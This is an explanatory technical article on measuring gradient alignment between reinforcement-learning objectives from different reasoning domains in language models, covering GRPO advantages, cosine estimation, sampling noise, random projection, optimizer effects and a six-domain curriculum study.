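# Gradient alignment between reinforcement-learning objectives from different reasoning domains

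## What is compared, and what the comparison is meant to show

Gradient alignment is the degree to which two training objectives move a neural network's weights in the same direction. Here, the network is a large language model trained by reinforcement learning, and the objectives come from different *domains*, or families of reasoning problems, such as math, code and logic puzzles. Each domain has its own prompts and its own way of checking an answer. At any point in training, researchers can calculate the direction in which each domain's rewards alone would move the weights, then measure the angle between two of those directions. A small angle means that the two domains' rewards would change the model in nearly the same way.

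Researchers are interested in gradient alignment because training on one domain changes a model's skill in others, and does so unevenly. *When Domains Interact* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on math, science, logic and puzzles, found that a model reached about 97% on a logic test only after training on logic problems. Training on math or science raised accuracy too, but just to roughly 30%. Researchers can find such patterns directly by training a separate model on each domain and testing it on all the others, but this is slow and expensive. Gradients take little extra compute to obtain, since training computes them anyway.

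### Rewards and advantages

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open recipe for improving language models after their initial training, introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). Earlier reinforcement learning for language models usually used a reward model, a second network that scores answers. RLVR replaces that network with a program that gives a fixed reward to answers it can verify as correct and zero to all others.

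For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek used rules of this kind in math, coding and logic. The model had to put its final answer to a math problem in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a program could compare it with the known solution. For competition programming, a compiler helped check the model's code against prepared test cases. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for placing its reasoning between designated tags, and gave this format reward the same weight as correctness.

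A reward of 1 means little by itself, because on an easy problem nearly every answer earns it. Training algorithms therefore compare each reward with a baseline, and the comparison yields the answer's *advantage*. Proximal policy optimization, the older standard, trains an additional network to estimate the baseline, typically one about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) did away with that network. Its algorithm, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the baseline. If the answers earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

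$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the model produces four answers, 408, 398, 418 and 308. Only 408 is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, train with four answers per prompt and divide by four when they compute the standard deviation. Dividing by three, as is usual for a sample, would give advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. When all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the weights.

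Dividing by the standard deviation raises the advantages on prompts where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question for R1. With that many answers, a right answer has an advantage of 1 if eight are right, and 3.87 if it is the only right one. So a domain's difficulty for the current model affects how much each answer counts in the domain's gradient, regardless of subject matter.

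The advantages enter the *policy gradient*, the direction in which the weights should move to raise the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* derives it for GRPO. With one update per batch of samples, and without the penalty that keeps the model close to a reference version of itself, it comes down to

$$g = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{A_1 s_1 + \dots + A_G s_G}{G}\right], \qquad s_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid q,\, y_{i,<t}).$$

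Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $q$ is the prompt, $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token (word fragment) of the $i$-th answer, including its written reasoning, and $T_i$ is the number of tokens in that answer. The model assigns each token a probability $\pi_\theta$, given everything before it. The term with $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in weight space that raises a token's log-probability fastest, and $s_i$ is the average of that direction over all the tokens of an answer. GRPO multiplies $s_i$ by the answer's advantage, then averages over answers and prompts. In the multiplication example, the update pushes up the probabilities of the tokens that led to 408 with a weight of 1.73, and pushes down those of the tokens in each wrong answer with a weight of 0.58.

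### The domain gradient and its cosine

A *domain gradient* is the same quantity computed from one domain's prompts and rewards alone, at one checkpoint, meaning one saved state of the weights. It holds one number per weight, so for a model with four billion weights it is an arrow in a space of four billion dimensions. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, compare the arrows of domains $A$ and $B$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

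$$\cos(g_A, g_B) = \frac{\langle g_A, g_B\rangle}{\|g_A\|\,\|g_B\|}.$$

The *gradient cosine* is the inner product of the two gradients (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal), and negative when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, which is called *gradient conflict*.

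The cosine can also be computed for a single layer, or for a single *module* within a layer, by keeping only the gradient entries that belong to it. A transformer layer has two main modules: an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token's representation on its own. Because the inner product over the whole model is the sum of the inner products over its modules, the whole-model cosine is a weighted sum of the module cosines. Each module's weight is proportional to the product of the two gradients' lengths within it. A whole-model cosine of zero can therefore mean that the gradients are orthogonal in every module, or that alignment in some modules cancels conflict in others.

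### What a step on one domain does to another

The link between this angle and transfer rests on a short piece of calculus. Let $L_B$ be the loss on domain $B$, defined as minus the expected reward, so that its gradient is $-g_B$. If the weights move by a small amount $\delta$, then to first order the loss changes by the inner product of its gradient with $\delta$:

$$L_B(\theta + \delta) \approx L_B(\theta) - \langle g_B, \delta\rangle.$$

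A training step of size $\eta$ along domain $A$'s gradient sets $\delta = \eta\, g_A$. Substitution gives

$$L_B(\theta + \eta\, g_A) - L_B(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\langle g_A, g_B\rangle.$$

If the inner product is positive, a step on $A$ should lower the loss on $B$; if it is negative, the step should raise it. Yang and colleagues use this argument to justify choosing training domains by gradient cosine. They describe the cosine as a version of the prediction that keeps only direction, since it has the same sign as the inner product but does not depend on the gradients' lengths.

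For example, in a model with two weights, let the math gradient be (3, 4), the code gradient (4, 3) and the logic gradient (4, −3), each of length 5. One training step on math, with a learning rate of $\eta$ = 0.1, moves the weights by (0.3, 0.4).

| Domain | Gradient | Inner product with math | Cosine with math | Predicted change in the domain's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | (3, 4) | 25 | 1 | −2.5 |
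| Code | (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 | −2.4 |
| Logic | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Code gains almost as much from the math step as math does. The predicted first-order change for logic is zero, the sum of +12 from the first weight and −12 from the second. If each weight were a separate module, the math and logic gradients would be perfectly aligned in the first module and directly opposed in the second.

The example also shows that the cosine ignores gradient length. If the code gradient were (0.4, 0.3), a tenth as long, its cosine with math would still be 0.96, but the predicted fall in code's loss would shrink from 2.4 to 0.24. A gradient that is orthogonal to one domain's gradient also need not be orthogonal to a similar domain's gradient. Logic is orthogonal to math, and math is nearly parallel to code, but the cosine between code and logic is 0.28, so a code step of the same size would lower the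 loss on logic by about 0.7.

These predictions may not hold over a full training run, because the approximation covers only one small step and drops the terms that depend on curvature, or how the gradients change as the weights move. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version of its model that learned by reinforcement learning alone, for 10,400 steps, each starting from new weights with new gradients. The inner product of $g_A$ and $g_B$ is also symmetric, so for steps of equal $\eta$ the approximation implies that math helps code exactly as much as code helps math. *When Domains Interact*, however, reports asymmetric effects between domains. A cosine taken at one checkpoint cannot explain this asymmetry by itself. The cause may be the way gradients change over a run or the loose relation between loss and test accuracy.

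### Where the comparison comes from

Comparing gradients between tasks is older than RLVR. The практice comes from continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another, and multi-task learning, where it learns them together. In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018), Riemer, Cases and colleagues defined transfer between two training examples as a positive inner product of their gradients, and interference as a negative one. Under these definitions, the link between gradients and transfer is true by definition. If transfer instead means that training on one domain improves performance in another, and interference means that it lowers that performance, the link is an empirical claim.

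*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which studied computer vision and reinforcement-learning problems outside language, called two task gradients conflicting when their cosine is negative, and proposed removing the conflicting component before each update. The paper did not treat conflict as harmful in itself, since the average of the task gradients is still a correct direction for the combined objective. It hypothesized that conflict does damage only when the gradients also differ greatly in length and the curvature is high. Some work on language models treats conflict itself as a sign of interference. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls comparing gradients a commonly used diagnostic, and takes frequent conflict between math and chat gradients as an indication that updates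 for one domain can directly interfere with the other.

### Predicting effects and finding shared circuits

A gradient cosine can be used to predict transfer and interference between domains. For this use, it is enough that higher cosines go with better test scores in one domain after training on the other, across many pairs of domains. No explanation of the model's inner workings is needed.

Aligned gradients may not show that two domains rely on the same *circuits*. The term comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) treats a model as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and neurons and whose edges are the connections between them. A circuit is a part of that graph responsible for some behavior. Researchers test a proposed circuit with *knockouts*, switching components off and observing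 what the model then does.

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a three-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model tries combinations and marks each as failed until it reaches 40 × 14 / 20, which it marks with "this works". The researchers looked for attention heads (the separate units inside an attention block) that attend to the target number when the model has produced a correct solution, and found 33 among the model's 576. In a test on 300 solved problems, switching off three of these heads, all in the same layer, almost always broke the checking step, so the model labeled correct solutions as wrong and kept searching. It also sharply reduced the activity of neurons in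 later layers that promote words such as "success". Lee and colleagues present the three heads as a critical part of a verification circuit but do not claim to have found the whole circuit.

Two domains share a reasoning circuit if both need it. Sharing a circuit and having aligned gradients are separate properties, and either can occur without the other. For example, a format reward like DeepSeek's gives credit for the same tags on every problem. Early in training, math and logic gradients could align largely because both make those tags more likely. The cosine similarity between the gradients might then correctly predict that a training step on math improves logic scores, even though the two domains share no reasoning circuit.

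Two domains can also rely on the same circuit without their gradients aligning. A gradient reflects what training would change, and a model can depend on a circuit that training would leave unchanged. If every sampled answer in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the gradient, even if the model relied heavily on its verification heads. Lee and colleagues found that knocking out the 33 heads also disrupted checking in the base model, before any reinforcement learning, so at least some of the circuit already existed. When two domains do change a shared circuit, they may change it in opposite ways, and their gradients would then conflict because they share it.

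Overlap in weights also does not show that two domains share a computation. Riemer and colleagues connect gradient angles with weight sharing, and two gradients can have a nonzero inner product only if some weights appear in both. But a weight may serve more than one computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, notes that individual neurons often respond to seemingly unrelated concepts. The survey reserves "mechanistic" for analyses that engage with a model's internals and also establish cause and effect by intervening on them, and a gradient cosine involves no intervention. A direct test of sharing in the Countdown model would be to switch off the same three heads while the model checks its answer to a logic puzzle, and see whether it can still tell a right answer from a wrong one.

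## How a gradient cosine is estimated, and what can distort it

A domain gradient is an average over every prompt in the domain and every answer the model might give. Researchers can't compute that average exactly, so they estimate it from a sample. The cosine between two such estimates can be far from the cosine between the true gradients.

### The measurement, step by step

The measurement uses one checkpoint, because the first-order argument compares directions at a single point in weight space. The model at that checkpoint answers a batch of prompts from each domain. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) picks training problems by the cosine between each problem's gradient and the gradient of a small validation set. It samples new validation answers in every selection round, because answers from an older version of the model would bias the estimate.

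For a fixed total number of answers, the gradient estimate is less noisy when the answers are spread over many prompts. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) compared one answer to each of $B$ prompts with eight answers to each of $B/8$ prompts. Eight answers per prompt consistently gave a noisier gradient, and the gap was larger when the prompts came from several domains. GRPO cannot use one answer per prompt because it computes its baseline from a group of answers to the same prompt.

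The next step converts rewards into advantages and computes each domain's gradient without updating the weights. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards can distort the gradient's direction. *GradAlign* includes a proof that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the division changes the expected length of a single problem's gradient but not its direction. The change in length depends on how often the model solves the problem, so an average over many problems can still favor some problems' directions. With graded rewards, even a single problem's gradient can change direction. In the paper's counterexample, three equally likely answers earn 0, 1 and 3. The true gradient is proportional to (−4, −1, 5) and the normalized one to (−1, 0, 1), so their cosine is 0.98. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) used graded rewards in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, giving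 0.1 to a wrong answer in the right format.

Researchers then choose which weights to include. In single precision, one gradient of a four-billion-weight model takes up 16 gigabytes, so some studies keep only part of it. Wu and colleagues used the last attention block. To check this choice, they compared gradients from the first, middle and last blocks of a 36-block model. The gradients were similar in size and gave a consistent ranking of the tasks, with more noise in the earlier blocks. This comparison covered only the gradients' sizes, so the angles between them could still differ from block to block.

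Finally, researchers compute the cosine and repeat the measurement at later checkpoints. Some smooth the results. *Transferability for General Reasoning*, for example, keeps a moving average of each domain's compressed gradient. The amount of computation depends on how many gradients the comparison needs. *GradAlign* estimates that a gradient over 200 validation problems with 16 answers each adds about 2% to the computation of a training round, and that scoring 5,120 candidate problems one by one brings the total added computation to about 65%.

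### How noise shrinks a cosine

Suppose the estimate for domain $A$ is the true gradient plus an error, $\hat g_A = g_A + e_A$, and likewise for $B$. If the errors are independent and average zero, they cancel on average in the inner product:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle \hat g_A, \hat g_B\rangle = \langle g_A, g_B\rangle.$$

They do not cancel in the lengths, because a squared error is never negative:

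$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_A\|^2 = \|g_A\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|e_A\|^2.$$

The estimated cosine divides an inner product that is correct on average by gradient lengths that are too large, so it is too close to zero.

The *split-half cosine* shows by how much. Researchers draw two separate batches from the same domain and take the cosine between the two gradients. Perfect estimates would give 1. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) used this check on simulated robots, plotting the average cosine between repeated estimates against the number of samples. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the split-half cosines of two domains, then

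$$\text{measured cosine} \approx \text{true cosine} \times \sqrt{s_A\, s_B}.$$

For a true cosine of 0.6, and two domains with equally noisy gradients, the formula gives:

| Split-half cosine of each domain | Measured cosine |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 |

A reader who saw only the 0.03 would probably conclude that the two domains have nothing to do with each other.

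Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, derive the same effect for the cosine between a noisy gradient and the true one. When the noisy estimate is unbiased, the expected cosine is about $1/\sqrt{1+\nu/B}$, where $B$ is the number of sampled attempts and $\nu$ is the *noise scale*, the variance of a one-attempt estimate divided by the squared length of the average gradient. The cosine between two domains' noisy gradients is multiplied by one such factor for each domain.

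Wei and colleagues tested the formula on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged "half cheetah" run. The networks were small enough that about two million attempts gave a nearly exact reference gradient. They estimated the noise scale from batches of 65,536 attempts and used it to predict the cosines for six smaller batch sizes. The median error was 0.003 for the cheetah and 0.015 for the pendulum. GRPO's noise scale ranged from 13 for pendulum attempts of five actions to 4,032 for cheetah attempts of 200 actions. At the higher noise scale, a batch of about 212 attempts has a split-half cosine of only 0.05, and reaching 0.5 takes 4,032 attempts. The paper has no such measurements for language models.

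Noise differs between tasks, so it can also distort comparisons between pairs of domains. Math might look closer to code than to logic only because the code gradient is less noisy. Noise can also distort comparisons over time. Wu and colleagues found that gradients shrank during training on every task they studied. If the noise does not shrink as fast, the measured cosine will drift toward zero even when the true angle stays the same.

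The correction formula depends on a few assumptions:

- The errors must be independent. Answers in a GRPO group share a baseline, so the independent unit is the group and not the answer. If both halves contain answers to the same prompts, they will be too similar and the noise will look smaller than it is.
- The batches must be equally large. A researcher who cuts a batch in two gets a split-half cosine $s$ for half-sized batches, and the value for the full batch is $2s/(1+s)$. A split-half cosine of 0.05 then becomes 0.095, and a true cosine of 0.6 would read as 0.057.
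- The squared length of the estimate should vary little from batch to batch. Wei and colleagues prove a bound on the error that grows with this variation.

Dividing a measured cosine by $\sqrt{s_A s_B}$ recovers the true one in principle, but the result is unstable when the split-half cosines $s_A$ and $s_B$ are small, so collecting more samples is a better solution. For example, if the measured cosine is 0.03 and both split-half cosines are somewhere between 0.03 and 0.07, the true cosine could be anything from 0.43 to 1.

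Noise scatters individual estimates of the inner product without reversing the sign of its expected value. When the scatter is large compared with the average, close to half of the estimates will be negative. A count of how often two domains conflict during training will then include some conflicts that are due only to noise.

*GradAlign* scored math problems by the cosine between each problem's gradient and that of a validation set, using a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, then repeated the scoring with new random seeds. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.30 with 32 answers per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. These are correlations between lists of cosines, not split-half cosines, but they suggest that a stable estimate can require hundreds of answers per problem.

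A study can correctly identify which gradients are closest even when noise makes all its cosine values far too low. In another of the paper's experiments, only about 12% of the training pool came from the number game Countdown, and the rest came from math and general web problems. Ranking problems by their gradients' cosine with a Countdown validation gradient produced a selection that was 93% Countdown at the start of training, even with only 16 answers per problem.

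### Chance level and random projection

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly orthogonal. If they are *isotropic*, meaning that every direction is equally likely, the cosine between two of them averages zero and has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions. For a model with four billion weights, the standard deviation is about 0.000016, so a cosine of 0.03 would be nearly 1,900 standard deviations from zero.

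This standard is too easy to meet, because there is no reason to expect gradient noise to be isotropic. If the noise effectively occupied 10,000 directions instead of four billion, the chance level would be 0.01. A more realistic baseline is the cosines obtained after shuffling the rewards among the answers to each prompt and recomputing the gradients. This removes the link between an answer and its reward but keeps the model, prompts and text the same.

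*GradAlign* ran a similar test for another purpose. It replaced the rewards on half of the training problems with coin flips, then selected the quarter of the problems with the highest cosines. At the start, 17.8% of the selected problems had random rewards, compared with the 50% expected from a random selection. By step 100, the share had risen to 29.9%. The cosine clearly reflected real signal, but a fair number of gradients from random rewards also scored high.

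*Random projection* adds another source of error. To avoid storing billions of numbers, researchers multiply every gradient by the same random matrix, which reduces it to $r$ numbers. If the matrix entries are independent, with mean zero and variance $1/r$, the projection preserves inner products on average. Because the randomness is in the matrix, the cosine after projection has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{r}$ for any two orthogonal gradients.

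With 4,096 dimensions, the projection error has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. A single projected cosine of 0.03 is therefore less than two standard deviations from zero, even if both gradients are exact. More dimensions or an average over several random matrices would reduce this error, but sampling more answers would not. Using one matrix for a whole run makes gradients from different steps comparable, but it can repeat much the same error at every step.

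### The gradient is not the step

Training changes the weights by a different amount than even an exact gradient would indicate, because an *optimizer* turns gradients into steps. Language models are usually trained with Adam or its variant AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. As a result, weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. On the first step, ignoring a tiny constant, every weight moves up or down by exactly the learning rate.

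This rescaling can reverse the predicted effect of a step on another domain. For example, suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient is (3, 1) for domain $A$ and (1, −2) for domain $B$. Their inner product is 3 − 2 = 1, so a plain gradient step on $A$ should help $B$ a little. Adam's first step on $A$ points along (1, 1), whose inner product with $B$'s gradient is 1 − 2 = −1, so it should hurt $B$.

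For a step $u_A$ that the optimizer takes on domain $A$, the predicted fall in $B$'s loss is $\langle g_B, u_A\rangle$, which is not symmetric in $A$ and $B$. In the example, Adam's first step on $B$ points along (1, −1), and its inner product with $A$'s gradient is 3 − 1 = 2, so training on $B$ helps $A$ even though training on $A$ hurts $B$. The optimizer is therefore one possible cause of the asymmetric transfer between domains that *When Domains Interact* reports.

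Other parts of training also separate the gradient from the step:

- *Momentum*, Adam's running average of the gradient, carries over earlier gradients. When a run mixes domains, a step on a math batch still contains some of the last code batch.
- *Gradient clipping* shortens any gradient above a set length. It leaves the direction alone but changes how much a batch counts.
- *Ratio clipping*, which GRPO takes over from proximal policy optimization, stops further pushes on a token whose probability has already moved far enough since the model sampled the answer. It can turn the gradient, though only after the model has moved away from the version that produced the answers.

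Wei and colleagues avoided most of these complications in their control tasks by taking fixed-length steps directly along the gradient. They note that in language models, AdamW, updates on older answers and averaging over tokens all weaken the link.

### Unequal gradient sizes

Gradient length, which the cosine ignores, can differ widely between tasks. Wu and colleagues used GRPO to train the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. One set of runs mixed programming, Countdown, competition math (the MATH dataset) and FinQA, which asks questions about financial tables and text. Another set mixed DeepScaleR (hard math), MATH (somewhat easier) and basic arithmetic. Each task was equally likely to supply a training example.

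To keep noise from inflating the gradient lengths, they split each batch in two and used the inner product of the two halves' gradients as the squared length. On Qwen2.5-7B, the squared length for programming was up to 15 times that for MATH. In the math runs, the squared length for arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the other datasets, so its gradient was up to about 5.7 times as long.

Suppose the arithmetic gradient is 5.7 times as long as a harder dataset's gradient and orthogonal to it. Their sum then has a cosine of 0.99 with the arithmetic gradient and only 0.17 with the other. The arithmetic gradient dominates the sum even though the two datasets do not conflict.

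The larger gradients did not bring larger gains. Wu and colleagues measured the gain as the rise in average training reward around a given step. Programming had one of the lowest gains of the four tasks. Arithmetic, which the model soon solved almost perfectly, had the lowest gain of the three math datasets in the second half of training. Within a single task, however, larger gradients tended to go with larger gains. Differences in reward, advantage and answer length did not explain the imbalance between tasks.

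They also tried sampling tasks more often when their gradients were larger, with a floor of 10% for each task. Average test accuracy fell in five of the six comparisons:

| Model | Four tasks, equal sampling | Four tasks, sampling by gradient size | Math datasets, equal sampling | Math datasets, sampling by gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 50.5% | 63.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.6% | 46.1% | 55.6% | 55.2% |
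| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0% | 60.5% | 69.7% | 66.0% |

Some of these differences are small. Wu and colleagues argue that gradient size is a poor guide to how much a model can still improve on a task, not that the method is always worse.

That may be why the cosine sometimes works better than the inner product, even though the first-order formula uses the inner product. *GradAlign* found that the cosine separated real rewards from random ones better. *CompassPlay* (2026) trains one model to both invent coding tasks and solve them, and rewards it for inventing tasks whose gradients align with a reference gradient. With the cosine as the reward, accuracy late in training averaged 58.3% on coding and 48.1% on math, compared with 56.0% and 45.2% with the inner product. Each figure comes from a single run, and the inner product was ahead on math until about step 160 of 200.

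### Which answers the gradient comes from

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *BPPO*, compared the gradients of correct and wrong answers. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answer grade-school math problems 16 times each, at three settings of sampling randomness, and computed a gradient for every answer. Gradients were much more similar between two correct answers to the same prompt, or two wrong ones, than between answers to different prompts. The similarity between the gradients of a correct and a wrong answer was low and negative.

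The negative sign may come partly from the advantage. If each gradient is weighted by its answer's advantage, as in GRPO, correct and wrong answers get opposite signs, so two nearly identical texts would produce opposed gradients if only one were right. The similarities are also hard to compare with those in other studies, because Zhao and colleagues kept at most the 100,000 largest entries of each gradient, less than 0.01% of the model's weights, and reported ratios to the similarity between prompts instead of plain cosines.

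Their training results support the idea that answers of the same kind are largely redundant. Updating on only the shortest correct and shortest wrong answer in each group of 16 gave 76.5% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for updating on all 16. Sixteen answers to one prompt therefore carry much less information than sixteen independent samples, which fits the finding that a fixed budget is better spread across many prompts.

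Some studies replace the reinforcement-learning gradient with the gradient that makes the model more likely to write a known correct solution, often called a *gold solution*. This avoids the noise of sampling answers, but the gradient has no term that lowers the probability of the model's own mistakes, and the solution may be unlike anything the model would write.

*CompassPlay* uses this less compute-intensive kind of gradient. It computes the reference gradient from gold solutions to 32 competition-math problems, and each invented task's gradient from a verified solution to that task. One test replaced both with REINFORCE gradients, the basic form of policy gradient, using a pool of 128 reference problems with eight sampled answers each. A run of 200 steps then took 161 GPU-hours instead of 93. After 93 GPU-hours, the version with gold solutions was more accurate on coding and math.

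Part of that advantage was speed, since the REINFORCE version nearly caught up on coding. It averaged 58.3% over the last quarter of its full run, against the gold-solution version's average of 58.4% over three runs. On math it remained behind, at 48.1% against 50.4%. The test compares how useful the two kinds of gradient are for training and doesn't measure whether they point the same way. A cosine between gold-solution gradients is therefore weak evidence about the cosine between reinforcement-learning gradients.

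### What to ask of a reported cosine

A study that reports a gradient cosine between domains should also give:

- each domain's split-half cosine, from batches with different prompts and of the same size as in the main comparison;
- the number of prompts, the number of answers per prompt and how often the model was right in each domain;
- the weights included and, if the study used random projection, the number of dimensions;
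- a chance level from shuffled rewards, not just $1/\sqrt{d}$;
- the lengths of the gradients, corrected for noise;
- whether the vectors are raw gradients or optimizer steps, and whether they come from rewards or gold solutions;
- the spread of the readings over checkpoints and repeated runs.

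## Six domains compared during training, with math, code and logic among them

In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang and colleagues tracked the gradient cosines between six reasoning domains through entire training runs. They wanted a *curriculum*, a rule for how often to train on each domain, that favors domains whose gradients align with the others'. They call it the transfer-aware curriculum (TAC). The paper reports the cosines and some evidence on whether using them to set the curriculum helps.

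### The domains and the training runs

Most of the problems come from GURU, a collection of 92,000 problems with checkable answers that Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, assembled for RLVR. The six domains are:

- math, mainly competition problems;
- code, where the model writes a program that must pass a set of tests;
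- logic, which includes colored-grid puzzles and "zebra" puzzles, where the model works out from clues who lives where and does what;
- simulation, where the model predicts a program's output from its input, or the reverse, without running it;
- table, which consists of questions about the contents of one or more tables;
- science, for which Yang and colleagues replaced GURU's open-ended questions with multiple-choice ones that a simple rule can check.

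The researchers capped each domain at 1,000 prompts because math and science would otherwise have outnumbered the rest by about a hundred to one. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, using a variant of GRPO. They started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama because the base version gave no correct answers in several domains, which would have made every advantage there zero.

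Each training step used 64 prompts from a single domain, so two passes over 6,000 prompts come to about 190 steps. Yang and colleagues ran each method three times on the same training problems, with a different random seed each time.

### From a gradient to a cosine

TAC reuses gradients that training computes anyway. The estimate takes five steps:

1. The training code splits the 64 prompts into four mini-batches of 16 and updates the weights after each. TAC takes the gradient $g_t$ of the last mini-batch and keeps only the entries that belong to the model's last four layers.
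2. It reduces this gradient to 4,096 numbers by random projection, using a matrix $P$ whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability, up to a scaling factor.
3. It divides the result by its own length, so that a step with a long gradient counts no more than a step with a short one: $v_t = P^\top g_t / \|P^\top g_t\|$.
4. It adds the result to a running average for the domain $m$ that supplied the prompts: $h_m \leftarrow 0.8\,h_m + 0.2\,v_t$.
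5. Every two steps, it computes the cosine between the running averages of each pair of domains.

In the running average, the newest gradient has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, the one before that 0.128, and so on. If the errors in successive gradients are independent and equally large, the variance of the average is the variance of one gradient times the sum of the squared weights:

$$0.2^2\,(1 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^4 + \dots) = \frac{0.04}{1 - 0.64} = \frac{1}{9}.$$

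The running average is therefore about as noisy as a plain average of nine gradients, which together cover 144 prompts. In a timing test with a smaller projection of 1,024 numbers, the whole procedure added about one second to a 115-second training step.

This method has low overhead, but because each step trains on one domain, the math and code averages never contain gradients from the same version of the weights. The first-order argument for the cosine compares two gradients at the same weights. If TAC chose all six domains equally often, nine gradients from one domain would span about 50 steps, more than a quarter of the run. The math average reaches back further, because TAC chose math least often. If a domain's gradient changes direction as the model learns, averaging over different stages of training will probably pull the cosines toward zero. It could also make two domains look close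 because TAC happened to train on them around the same time.

Stopping training at a few checkpoints and computing all six gradients at each one would give a cleaner measurement. But it would require generating new answers to prompts from every domain, and generating answers is already the slowest part of a training step.

### Small cosines in a steady pattern

Nearly all the cosines stayed between −0.15 and 0.15 throughout training (angles of about 81 to 99 degrees), so the gradients for every pair of domains were close to orthogonal. To first order, a cosine of 0.15 means that a step along one domain's gradient gives the other domain 15% of the gain it would get from an equally long step along its own, and a cosine of −0.15 means a loss of the same size.

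Within this narrow range, the pattern was fairly stable. The table domain had the strongest positive cosines with simulation and science, and it also ended up positively aligned with logic. Math and code had negative cosines with nearly every other domain, and their cosine with each other was the most negative.

Yang and colleagues give no split-half cosines, so readers can't tell how much sampling noise has shrunk these values. The largest cosines are well above the projection error of about 0.016, but many smaller ones may not be. Averaging over the three runs doesn't reduce that error, because all the runs used the same random matrix.

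Reinforcement-learning gradients from different tasks can align much more closely than they do in TAC. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on ten algorithmic puzzles one after another and found an average cosine of 0.345 between the tasks' gradients, with positive cosines for 82% of the pairs. Their tasks all belong to one family, and their model and measurement method differ from TAC's, so the two sets of numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, the difference suggests that the near-orthogonality in TAC is related to how different the six domains are.

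### Does pretraining explain the isolation of math and code?

Yang and colleagues attribute the separation of math and code from the other four domains to pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, which already included a lot of math and code for models such as Qwen3. In their view, further training in math and code sharpens existing skills along directions specific to each domain, while the other four domains still share directions that improve reasoning more generally.

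The paper does not test this explanation. A test would require measuring the cosines in models pretrained on different amounts of math and code. If the explanation is right, math and code should be less isolated in the models pretrained on less of them.

There are also reasons to doubt the pretraining explanation. Cheng and colleagues list science, along with math and code, among the domains that base models have seen most of. Science should then be isolated too, yet its gradient aligned with that of the table domain, though TAC's science questions come from a different source, which may matter. Cheng and colleagues instead use heavy pretraining to explain why math, code and science benefit easily from training on other domains. They argue that the model already has the knowledge and almost any reinforcement learning brings it out. The two hypotheses could both be true, but a negative cosine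 between math and most other domains is hard to reconcile with math gaining from nearly all of them.

Answer format may also influence gradient alignment. The math, table and simulation prompts all require the final answer in a box, the logic prompts mostly require it between tags, and the code prompts require a program. Format might explain why table and simulation are close to each other and code is separate, but not why math is isolated, since math also uses the box.

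### How well the cosines match measured transfer

Yang and colleagues also measured transfer directly, by training a separate model on each domain and testing it on the others. Training on table problems raised simulation accuracy by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 for math. Across all targets, table was among the most helpful training domains and math was the least helpful. This agrees with the gradient ranking, where table comes first and math and code come last.

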